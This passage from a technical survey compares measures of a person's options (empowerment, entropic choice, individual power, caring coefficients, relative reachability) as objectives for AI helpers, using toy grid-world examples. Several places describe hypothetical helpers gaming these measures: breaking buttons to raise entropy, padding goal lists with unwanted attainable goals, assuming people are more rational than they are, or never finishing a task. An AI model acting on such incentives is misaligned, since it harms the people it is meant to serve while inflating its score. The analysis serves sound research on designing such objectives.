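To calculate either kind of empowerment, the helper has to know about the recipient's actions as well as their results. Franzmeyer and colleagues, whose helper observes only changes of state, proposed three simpler measures:

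- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the recipient might be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the recipient's state after n steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the recipient's next action. It equals entropic choice for a single step if different actions always lead to different states.

All three measures depend on the recipient's own policy, so even discrete choice counts only the states that the recipient's actual behaviour might lead to. It gives a state the recipient enters once a year the same weight as one it enters every day. Entropic choice accounts for how likely each state is, and is never greater than the logarithm of discrete choice.

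The difference matters because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational recipient, which occasionally takes even a poor action. If the recipient in case D pressed button 1 97% of the time and each of the other buttons 1% of the time, its discrete choice would be 4 rooms, but its entropic choice would be only 0.24 bits.

Entropic choice needs a correction when a helper is present. The state includes both agents, so a helper could raise the entropy by wandering around at random, which would do nothing for the recipient. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore use the entropy that remains once one knows what the helper did:

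H(S | helper's actions) = H(S, helper's actions) − H(helper's actions).

The correction also removes any variety that the helper forces on the recipient. Suppose the recipient always presses button 1, and the helper chooses at random whether that button leads to room 1 or room 2. The recipient's location then has 1 bit of entropy, but none given the helper's action. Franzmeyer and colleagues simplify the calculation in their grid worlds by assuming that the helper will stay where it is for all n steps. A helper standing on the door switch therefore gets credit for the open door even if it is about to walk away.

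Effective empowerment is H(S) − H(S|A), where A stands for the recipient's actions, and entropic choice is H(S) alone. The two measures are equal when H(S|A) is zero, which is the case if the two agents' actions fully determine what happens. In a deterministic world, a helper can therefore measure effective empowerment without observing the recipient's actions. If chance also plays a part, entropic choice is higher by exactly the amount of noise.

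### Scoring the four-room example

The scores below are for a horizon of one button press.

| | A: all doors open | B: two doors shut | C: broken buttons | D: always presses button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropic choice | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Discrete choice | 4 rooms | 2 rooms | 4 rooms | 1 room |
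| Immediate choice | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In case C, the recipient might end up in any room but cannot choose which one. Its entropic choice is as high as in case A, because entropy is the same whether the variety comes from the recipient's decisions or from chance. A helper trained on entropic choice would have no reason to repair the buttons. In case D it would even have a reason to break them, since this would raise the score from 0 to 2 bits, although the recipient would then end up in the wrong room three quarters of the time. The correction for the helper's actions does not prevent this, because knowing that the helper broke the buttons does not reveal which room comes next.

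Discrete choice has the same fault. Yang and colleagues make a related argument against measures based on which states remain accessible, because a person may still reach a state only because someone else or an outside force takes them there. Yang and colleagues use mutual information to detect this loss of influence.

Immediate choice fails in a different way in case B. The recipient still presses all four buttons equally often, so its next action has 2 bits of entropy, even though half of the rooms are now out of reach. The measure assumes that different actions lead to different states, which is no longer true. The helper could shut all the doors but one without lowering the score, as long as the recipient did not change its behaviour.

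Case D is harder to fix. The recipient always does the same thing, so it has no options under any measure that depends on its policy. That score is already the minimum, so the helper could shut all four doors without lowering it, including the door to room 1, the only one the recipient uses.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a person's goal and the current situation always determine what the person does, the person's actions generate no directed information once the goal is fixed. On such a measure, people who know exactly what they want and how to get it have no influence, and their score rises only if they hesitate, make mistakes or experiment.

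Yang and colleagues describe two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment, even if it does not choose to leave. That is true of empowerment in the original sense. But their formula for effective empowerment uses the agent's actual policy, so a key that the agent never uses adds nothing.

Only empowerment ranks cases A and D highest, B in the middle and C lowest, as most people probably would if asked what the recipient is able to do. But it gets case D right for the same reason that it counts rooms behind keypads with unknown codes.

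### Averaging over what the recipient might want

A defender of effective empowerment can reply that the helper does not know which room the recipient wants, so it should average over the possibilities. If the recipient is equally likely to want each of the four rooms and would press the matching button, then all four buttons are equally likely from the helper's perspective, and case D scores 2 bits, the same as case A. The theorem by Myers and colleagues averages over many possible reward functions in this way. They suggest the average could represent uncertainty about one person's objective or a population of people with different objectives.

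Ruiz-Serra and colleagues develop this idea by treating the goal as a random variable. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and the series of states that follows. If the goal and the situation determine every action, goal revelation equals the directed information from the recipient's actions to the states, calculated without knowledge of the goal.

A comparison of goal revelation with empowerment used 1,000 random environments, each with 50 starting states, eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal. The averages were close, at 0.50 bits for goal revelation and 0.59 bits for empowerment, but the same starting state scored highest on both measures in only 58% of the environments.

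Averaging solves the problem in case D, but the helper again needs the candidate goals, probabilities and model of behaviour that goal inference requires. It still never has to decide which goal is the real one. The helper cannot get these inputs by watching the recipient in case D, which has only ever pressed button 1. If the recipient would press button 1 out of habit whatever it wanted, the average is still zero. The helper could pool observations of many people instead, but its measure for this recipient would then count rooms that other people want.

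Goal revelation can also be high when the recipient never reaches its goal. Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that each one leads to the next room along, and the recipient keeps pressing the button that used to lead to the room it wants. It always ends up in the wrong room, but an observer could still work out from that room which one it wanted, so goal revelation stays at 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no amount of goal revelation guarantees any chance of success. Empowerment would also stay at 2 bits, but with more justification, because the recipient could learn the new layout and choose any room.

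### How far ahead to look

All these measures can change with the horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that, over a single step, an agent in a small locked room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, as long as the walls are at least one step away.

A horizon that is too short can make a helper useless or even harmful. In the door world described earlier, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that a helper with a short horizon and a low discount factor left the door shut. In the corridor world, a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance because the dead end beyond it offered few options. This kept the recipient from the apple. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper opened the door in the first world and stayed out of the way in the second.

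A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. Over 100 steps, an agent in the 10-by-10 maze could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one state to another. A helper using this measure would ignore delays. It could send the recipient all the way around the building without lowering the score, provided the recipient could still get everywhere within the horizon. Only lasting losses would affect the score.

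Long horizons also require much more computation. With five actions, there are about 10 million possible action sequences over ten steps and 95 trillion over twenty. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes the same exponential growth, which makes the calculation intractable beyond some horizon.

Empowerment calculated over a short horizon can sometimes provide information about the whole environment. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment also tended to be close to all the other cells on average. Salge and colleagues warn that this is not true in general. In a similar world with a pushable box, the relationship does not hold when the agent is too far away to reach the box within the horizon.

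Myers et al. and Ji et al. avoid a fixed cut-off by measuring the state after a random number of steps, where γ is the probability of continuing for another step. This takes both the near and the more distant future into account, but the designer still has to choose γ, which sets the timescale.

### Which differences count

Any measure based on states also depends on when two states count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if what the reader feels also counts. They chose to count the differences that the agent itself can perceive. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), accordingly describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism".

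In the box world, an agent that can push the box and perceive where it is has higher empowerment near the box, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, its empowerment is the same everywhere. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives the general rule that empowerment over observations cannot exceed empowerment over the underlying states. The two are equal only if the agent's observations distinguish all the final states that the best probing distribution uses. A helper that relies on its own, sharper sensors may therefore count options that the recipient could never notice.

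Even differences that a person can perceive may not matter to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. In their example, a helper must choose between two settings. One gives a person control of seven switches irrelevant to anything the person might want, but blocks all four of their possible goals. The other makes the goals reachable but freezes the switches.

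With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person cannot achieve any goal. The helper makes the same choice if it counts only final states, because the person can reach 64 switch settings (6 bits) but only five outcomes with the goals (2.32 bits).

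A continuous world may have infinitely many states, so researchers have to decide how finely to distinguish them. They usually add a little random noise to the result, which makes very similar states hard to tell apart. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to moving robots, argues that the amount of noise does not affect which state has the highest empowerment, because reducing the noise raises every state's score equally.

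But this holds only if all the options are continuous. A recipient's ability to slide a chair along a four-metre wall is worth 8.6 bits if positions a centimetre apart count as different, and 12 bits if positions a millimetre apart do. Access to four rooms is worth 2 bits at either resolution.

Ji and colleagues prove that a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a new reward, provided the environment has a finite number of states and the possible rewards favour none of them in advance. There is no such guarantee in continuous environments, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for obtaining a reward.

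One remedy is to measure only the features that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in its definition, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control. With a sensor for location, the measure would count the four rooms but not the position of the chair. But a designer who chooses a sensor for someone else has to judge what matters to that person, and avoiding such judgements was one of the main reasons for measuring options.

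## Measuring how many possible goals another agent could attain

Empowerment counts every difference a recipient can make, including differences that nobody cares about. Heitzig and Potham's helper instead estimates, for each goal on a long list, how likely the recipient would be to attain that goal if it tried. The helper then combines these estimates into a single number, *individual power*, without having to work out which goal the recipient has.

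### Goal-attainment capability

A goal here is a set of states. The goal of being in room 1, for example, is the set of all states in which the recipient is in room 1, whatever else is true of them. *Goal-attainment capability*, C(s, g), is the discounted probability that a recipient in state s would reach goal g if it pursued g:

- If s already belongs to g, C is 1.
- If the interaction has ended and s does not belong to g, C is 0.
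- Otherwise, C is γ times the average C of the next state.

The average accounts for chance, the recipient's mistakes, the helper's policy, and how other people behave given the goals they might have. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a button takes the recipient to the right room 80% of the time and otherwise to a room it cannot leave. From the hall, the recipient's capability for the right room is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One step before the hall, it is 0.9 × 0.72 ≈ 0.65. If no state can recur, the helper can calculate every C by working backwards from the final states.

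Because γ already makes distant goals count for less, the designer does not have to choose a number of steps. Discounting also avoids a problem with empowerment. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

Capability depends on the model of the recipient as much as on the model of the world. Empowerment counts the room behind the four-digit keypad in full, but a recipient with one guess and no code has a capability of at most 1 in 10,000 for reaching it. If the helper tells the recipient the code, that capability rises to nearly 1, so a helper trained on this measure has a reason to share information.

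### Combining the goals

Individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all goals g on the list and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Without discounting, a recipient that can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham proved that any measure that satisfies seven axioms must have this form, apart from the choice of unit. The first four are fairly mild:

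- It does not matter which goal is which.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which situation offers more power.
- Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.

One can therefore transform each capability in the same way, add up the results and then transform the total. The remaining axioms determine the two transformations.

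The most important of them is *reliability preference*. Suppose one recipient has two buttons that lead reliably to rooms 1 and 2. Another has two buttons that each pick a room at random, one between rooms 1 and 2 and the other between rooms 3 and 4. The second recipient has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four rooms it wants. With ζ = 1, both recipients have 1 bit, since their totals, 1 + 1 and 4 × ½, are both 2. With ζ = 2, the second recipient's total falls to 4 × ¼ = 1, so it has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham think the first recipient should count as more powerful, which requires ζ to be greater than 1.

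The axiom's general form is harder to accept, because it requires power to rise whenever capability moves from a harder goal to an easier one. If the chances of reaching two rooms change from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%, the sum of squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82. A helper would make this change even though a recipient that wanted the second room would reach it a quarter as often.

Under another axiom, a delay that multiplies all capabilities by the same factor must not change which of two situations ranks higher. The transformation of each capability must therefore be a power, C^ζ.

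The last axiom is additivity over independent domains. Suppose the recipient also controls a lamp in another building, and each goal combines a room with a lamp setting. The recipient can attain 4 × 2 = 8 combined goals, which is worth 3 bits: 2 for the rooms and 1 for the lamp. Only a logarithm turns products into sums. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) still called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". Taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher for one recipient, but it matters when a helper averages over uncertain outcomes or combines the power of several people.

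### What the axioms leave open

Six further axioms about C imply only that it is calculated by transforming the capabilities of the possible next states, averaging the results and transforming that average. They do not require C to be a discounted probability. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula of this kind and described the choice as pragmatic.

The preference for sure outcomes over coin tosses depends on the pragmatic choice as well as on the axiom. The axioms would also allow C to be γ times the square root of the average *squared* capability of the next state. With γ close to 1, a 50% chance would then count as a capability of 0.71. At ζ = 2, squaring 0.71 gives 0.5 again, so the recipient with the two random buttons would have a total of 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as the recipient with the two reliable ones.

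The axioms also don't fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A recipient with full control over k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and one that gets the same outcome whatever it does has 0 bits. A recipient that gets each outcome with equal probability, whatever it does, has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. When ζ is 2, this last value is −log₂ k, which is as far below zero as full control is above it. This symmetry is not evidence of how much people care about reliability.

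Finally, the proof assumes that every state belongs to at least one goal. The recipient therefore always counts as attaining at least one goal, so its power can't be negative. The symmetry argument drops this assumption. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drop it, and in their work individual power falls to minus infinity when no goal is attainable.

### Scoring the four-room example

The scores below are calculated with the four rooms as the only goals and without discounting. In every row except the last, the recipient presses the best button for its goal.

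| | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: all doors open | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| B: two doors shut | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C: broken buttons | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| D: would press another button if it wanted another room | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| D: would press button 1 whatever it wanted | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In case C, the recipient has a 25% chance of reaching any given room, so at ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which gives −2 bits. If being in the hall also counted as a goal, cases A, B and C would score 2.32, 1.58 and 0.32 bits, and their ranking would stay the same.

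A settled aim lowers the recipient's effective empowerment but not its individual power, since C depends on what the recipient would do if it had other goals. If the helper shut rooms 2, 3 and 4, individual power would fall from 2 bits to 0. Breaking the buttons would also lower individual power, although it would raise entropic choice.

The score depends on the model of the recipient. Suppose the recipient presses button 1 out of habit half the time and otherwise presses the button that matches its goal. Its capability is 1 for room 1 and 0.5 for each other room, which gives a score of 0.81 bits. The recipient's behaviour can't show whether 2, 0.81 or 0 bits is the right score.

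The measure also gives sensible results in two cases that the information-based measures handled badly. If someone rewires the buttons and the recipient keeps pressing the old ones, every capability is zero, although goal revelation is unchanged. In the choice between seven irrelevant switches and four attainable goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that each goal has a capability of 0 if the helper chooses the switches and 1 if it chooses the goals, so a helper that maximises individual power makes the goals attainable.

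In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham tried the approach in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their destination. The helper did not know the destination and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The test used only one layout and did not compare the helper with one trained differently.

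### The relation to empowerment

For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment if the recipient always picks the best action and every outcome is a goal. If two buttons each lead to the wrong room 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits and individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits. For higher values of ζ, individual power is at least as high as empowerment minus a noise penalty of (ζ − 1) · H(S|A). With the broken buttons and ζ = 2, both equal −2 bits. They conjecture a similar result for longer series of actions.

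The relation no longer holds if the recipient makes mistakes. Suppose both buttons work perfectly but the recipient presses the wrong one 40% of the time. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, but its individual power at ζ = 1 is log₂(0.6 + 0.6) ≈ 0.26 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a bound in the other direction. If the goals are mutually exclusive and equally likely, high individual power guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and therefore of empowerment. For example, a recipient that could attain either of two goals 90% of the time must have at least 0.53 bits of goal revelation and at least 0.53 bits of empowerment. High empowerment does not guarantee any particular level of individual power, as the example of the switches shows.

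The two measures also disagree in less contrived cases. In the 1,000 random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used to compare goal revelation with empowerment, individual power at ζ = 1 averaged 1.23 bits and empowerment averaged 0.59 bits. The correlation between their rankings of the starting states was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. Every outcome was a goal in these environments, which makes the two measures more likely to agree.

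### How many options to offer

Because individual power allows for mistakes, it can fall when the recipient has more to choose from. Suppose a helper can offer any number k of options, each leading to a different outcome, and the recipient wants exactly one of the outcomes. A Boltzmann-rational recipient gives the right option a value of 1 and the others a value of 0, so it picks the right one with probability

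p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Individual power is then log₂ k + ζ log₂ p. One more option increases the first term at a rate proportional to 1/k and decreases the second at a rate proportional to ζ/(e^β + k − 1). The two rates are equal when

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power |
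|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 bits |

With more than 40 options, the recipient would have less power than with one. Empowerment, by contrast, would keep rising as log₂ k, where k is the number of options, so a helper that maximised it would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their helper would avoid overwhelming people.

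That conclusion is too generous, because a recipient with six options still picks the wrong one 40% of the time. Greater rationality doesn't help, because at ζ = 2 the helper keeps adding options until the recipient's chance of picking the right one falls to about half. With β = 5, for example, the formula gives 147 options. Raising ζ to 10 would reduce that to 16 options and the error rate to about 9%, but error rates played no part in the argument for ζ = 2.

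The recommended number is also very sensitive to β, rising from about 2 at β = 1 to 19 at β = 3, so a small error in estimating someone's rationality can change the size of the menu a lot. The formula also accounts only for mistakes, not for the time and effort of choosing or any regret afterwards.

The Boltzmann model is doubtful when some of the options are similar. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms that include the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which how much more likely a person is to choose one option than another must not depend on what else is available. Pitis considers this reasonable for unrelated options but not for similar ones. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely answers, adding "feline" as a third lowers the probability of "dog" in the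 model from a half to a third, even though "feline" is only another word for "cat".

People do not behave that way. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed online participants a map with equally good routes around the left and right sides of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. A separate group of 37 saw two extra routes on the right, both very similar to the original right-hand route. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share choosing left would drop to 23%, but it was 41%. The menu-size formula therefore makes most sense for options that are about equally different from one another, and it exaggerates how often people will choose wrongly when some options are near-duplicates.

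### Which goals to list

The choice of goals can change which situation scores higher, as Tarsney's two sets of controls for the four rooms show. The first set only rules out one room, while the second reaches a chosen room half the time. If the goals are the four individual rooms, the first set scores −1.17 bits at ζ = 2 and the second scores 0, so the helper prefers the second. If the goals are instead "anywhere but room 1", "anywhere but room 2" and so on, the first set scores 2 bits and the second scores 1.47, so the helper prefers the first.

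The measure also depends on how finely one divides the goals. If the list counts ten spots in room 1 as separate goals but has only one goal for each of the other three rooms, a helper that had to choose would keep room 1 open and shut the others. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lists can distort the measure. One remedy they propose, for worlds whose possible histories branch and never rejoin, is to make every state a goal. But the result then depends on how much detail the model contains. In 2025, they had argued against single-state goals, partly because refining the model would make the measure behave badly.

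They hope to get lists of goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would not require data about the particular recipient. The judgement about what matters would then come from the training data instead of a designer.

A helper that can influence the list of goals can cheat by adding attainable goals that no one would ever want, since every attainable goal increases the sum. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note this problem and are working on a design that prevents it. Similarly, a helper can raise its estimate of people's power, without changing their real situation, by assuming that they are more rational than they are. Heitzig and Potham call this danger "wishful thinking".

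### Between empowering and inferring

So far, every goal on the list has counted equally. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the helper weights the goals by its beliefs about what the recipient wants and updates these beliefs as it observes the recipient's behaviour. In experiments by Du and colleagues, goal inference worked better when the set of candidate goals was small and correct, and empowerment worked better when the set was large or wrong. This is a reason to combine the two approaches.

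One can write the weighted measure as log₂(N Σ w(g) · C(s, g)^ζ), where N is the number of goals and the weights w(g) add up to 1. With equal weights, this is individual power. In the four-room example with all doors open, shutting rooms 2, 3 and 4 then lowers the measure by 2 bits, while shutting only room 1 lowers it by 0.42 bits. If the helper has watched the recipient press button 1 many times, it might instead give room 1 a weight of 0.97 and each other room 0.01. With these weights, shutting rooms 2, 3 and 4 lowers the measure by only 0.04 bits, while shutting only room 1 lowers it by 5.06 bits.

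A helper that became completely certain of the goal would pursue it, as in goal inference. Heitzig and Potham propose controlling how close the helper comes to this by adjusting how quickly it learns and unlearns. If its beliefs drift back towards equal weights, rooms that the recipient has not used lately keep some of their value.

Unequal weights violate the axiom that all goals are treated alike, so the proof no longer applies to the formula. They also make the helper vulnerable again to errors in goal inference. If the recipient in case D presses button 1 only out of habit, a helper that learns quickly will give little weight to the room the recipient would rather be in, and will lose almost nothing by shutting that room's door.

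## Turning a measure into an objective: raising options or only preserving them

A measure of options affects what the helper does only once it becomes part of the helper's reward. A designer can put it there in four ways:

- *Alone.* The measure is the entire reward, as in the experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, and the helper has no other task.
- *As a weighted bonus.* The helper has its own task and earns r + αM, where r is the task reward, M measures the recipient's options, and α sets how much those options count.
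- *As a penalty for loss.* The helper earns r − β · max(M₀ − M, 0), where M₀ is the measure in a *baseline*, a situation that serves for comparison. Losses cost β per unit, and gains earn nothing.
- *As a constraint.* The helper maximises r but may not let M fall below a fixed level.

Suppose the helper in the four-room example also has to sweep the hall. Shutting the doors of rooms 3 and 4 would make sweeping easier but reduce the recipient's empowerment by 1 bit. Alternatively, the two doors might already be shut when the helper arrives, and the effort of opening them would reduce the helper's reward by 3 units. If α and β are both 5 and the baseline is the situation when the helper arrives, the four objectives lead to different behaviour.

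| | Shuts two doors to gain 3? | Shuts two doors to gain 8? | Opens two shut doors at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure alone | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted bonus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for loss | No | Yes | No |
| Constraint | No | No | No |

The first two objectives give the helper a reason to improve the recipient's situation, while the other two only give it a reason to avoid making that situation worse.

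In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a constraint because a robot that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. With a suitable penalty, it will break the eggs but walk around a vase in its way, since the detour loses it little reward. The drawback is that a large enough reward can outweigh any loss.

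### Caring about what others can do next

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, worked out the weighted bonus in most detail. In their basic set-up, the helper acts alone until its work ends in a *terminal state*, and other agents then start from the situation it leaves behind. The helper does not need to know who they are or what they want. It has a finite set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. These might belong to different agents or represent different things that one agent could want.

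At each ordinary step, the helper earns α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is its own reward. At the last step, it earns

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where s′ is the terminal state. The weights α₁ and α₂ are *caring coefficients*. With α₂ at 0 the helper ignores everyone else, and with α₁ at 0 it ignores its own reward.

The choice of value functions determines how far this departs from direct reward specification. If they cover many goals a recipient might have, the sum is the recipient's average ability to achieve them, much like POWER. If they come from the agents' actual rewards, the helper already knows what the others want. Alamdari and colleagues suggested deriving the value functions from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not try it.

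They also propose other ways to combine the value functions:

- *Worst case*: the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- *Worst-off agent*: the lowest αᵢ · Σ P(V) · V(s′) among the agents, where each agent i has its own caring coefficient αᵢ and its own set of value functions.
- *Loss only*: Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the helper started.

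To compare them, suppose the recipient wants exactly one of the four rooms, each with probability ¼, and presses the matching button. The value of a situation is the probability that the recipient reaches that room. The last column assumes that the helper started in case B.

| | Average case | Worst case | Loss only, from case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all four doors open | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: only rooms 1 and 2 open | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
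| Only rooms 3 and 4 open | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C: broken buttons | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The worst-case version ranks broken buttons above two shut doors, because with broken buttons every wish still has some chance of being fulfilled. Once one room is out of reach, this version also gives the helper no reason to keep the others open. The loss-only version doesn't reward opening doors, but it does count swapping rooms 1 and 2 for rooms 3 and 4 as a loss.

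A penalty on lost empowerment would miss that swap, since the recipient has 1 bit of empowerment either way. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with a robot that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase breaks, but the robot's empowerment may not change, because the robot has gained one reachable state and lost another.

In a small test by Alamdari and colleagues, several agents enter a room at different points to play with the same doll, and a helper decides where to leave it. With the average-case objective, the helper left the doll close to most of the agents. With the worst-case objective, it minimised the distance for the agent furthest away. With the loss-only objective, it didn't move the doll, because that would have made things worse for one agent.

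When values are positive, the worst-off-agent formula can favor the agent the helper is supposed to care about less. Suppose two agents can each expect a value of 10, and the helper's caring coefficients for them are 1 and 2. The weighted values are 10 and 20, so the minimum picks the first agent. If each agent expects −10 instead, the weighted values are −10 and −20, and the minimum picks the second agent, as intended.

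Separate coefficients also let the helper protect one agent at another's expense. In one example, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The helper crossed the garden when its coefficient for the owner was 0. At 1, it went around. At 10, it gave up 50 to build a fence, which forced the third agent to take the longer path too. The fence was worthwhile only at 10 because keeping the third agent out was then worth 200 to the helper, compared with 20 at a coefficient of 1.

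### The shared key

The main experiment took place in Craft-World, a grid world modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box. For this they need wood, a hammer and the key to a factory, and there is only one key. At first the agents worked one after the other. When α₂ was 0, the helper left with the key and the second agent could not make its box. With a small positive α₂, the helper put the key back on its way out. At higher values, the helper also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory, although the second agent could have fetched them with no more effort.

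In a second version, both agents worked at the same time, and the helper received a share of the second agent's reward as that agent earned it. This version removed the option to carry extra materials. With α₁ = 1, the rewards were as follows.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | Helper | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

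The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent use the key first lowers the helper's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so the helper does this only when α₂ exceeds 1, meaning it gives more weight to the other agent than to itself.

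Almost all of the benefit therefore came from a very small amount of concern. But the helper received the second agent's actual reward, and the second agent followed a fixed script that included waiting where the helper would return the key. The experiment shows what a caring coefficient does when the helper knows what the other agent wants. It doesn't test whether a measure of the other agent's options can replace that knowledge.

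### The incentive never to finish

In the version where the agents act one after the other, the helper receives the others' value only when it stops, which can give it a reason never to stop. Suppose it loses 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, α₂ is 1, and the next agent can expect −123. If the helper carries on forever, it loses 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in total. Stopping would bring a larger loss, so the helper never finishes.

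Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen if γ is 1, the helper's own reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to finish. Carrying on forever would then give an infinitely negative total reward, so every optimal policy finishes. This guarantee doesn't hold with discounting. A measure that is never negative, such as empowerment, would not create this incentive, but individual power would when it falls below zero, as it does with the broken buttons.

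### Counting the skills others could still use

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the same framework as a way for AI agents to respect people with different values. In its example, a robot chef in a student kitchen should clean up and not finish the milk. The paper also describes a version of the framework that needs no value functions. This version first appeared in an appendix to the 2021 paper.

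This version represents what others can do as a set of skills, which the paper calls "options", the hierarchical reinforcement learning term for multi-step actions. An agent can start each skill only from certain states. When the helper finishes, its bonus is α₂ times the probability that the next agent will be able to start the skill it wants to use. If all skills are equally likely to be wanted, the bonus is proportional to the number of skills that others could still start.

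The 2021 appendix tests this in a building with a locked mail room. The helper takes the key, collects a package and then has to leave the key in one of three places. The helper can go anywhere, but only two of the five other agents can enter room 1, four can enter room 2, and all five can enter the common area. The helper receives a penalty of 1 per step, and room 1 is the closest. It left the key in room 1 when α₂ was 1, in room 2 when α₂ was 5, and in the common area when α₂ was 25. Leaving the key in the common area instead of room 2 gives one more agent access, which raises the bonus by α₂/5. When α₂ is 25, that increase offsets the penalty for 5 steps. Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ as a budget for how much the helper is willing to give up.

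Counting skills is simple, but the count includes any skill the agent can start, even one that would go badly from there. Another version weights each skill by its value in that state, which again requires value functions. The 2021 appendix also suggests giving negative weight to skills whose results the helper dislikes, such as a deer's ability to eat the helper's vegetables. The formula would allow negative weights on a person's skills too.

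### Penalties that protect the helper's own options

Another line of research, mostly from 2018 to 2020, measures the acting agent's own options. The aim is to prevent *side effects*, such as a broken vase, without listing everything the agent must leave intact. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer use it, so penalizing the agent for losing its own options should also protect the vase.

The first of these penalties is *relative reachability*, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. In a deterministic world, this is γ raised to the number of steps on the fastest route, or 0 if there is no route. The agent's penalty in state s, compared with baseline state b, is β times

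(1/N) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where N is the number of states. Without discounting, an action that puts 20 of 100 states out of reach costs 0.2β.

An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a grid world with a box in the way, every push was irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The penalty was therefore at its maximum wherever the box went, so the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into a corner, where it could never get it out. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to a place where it could still move it.

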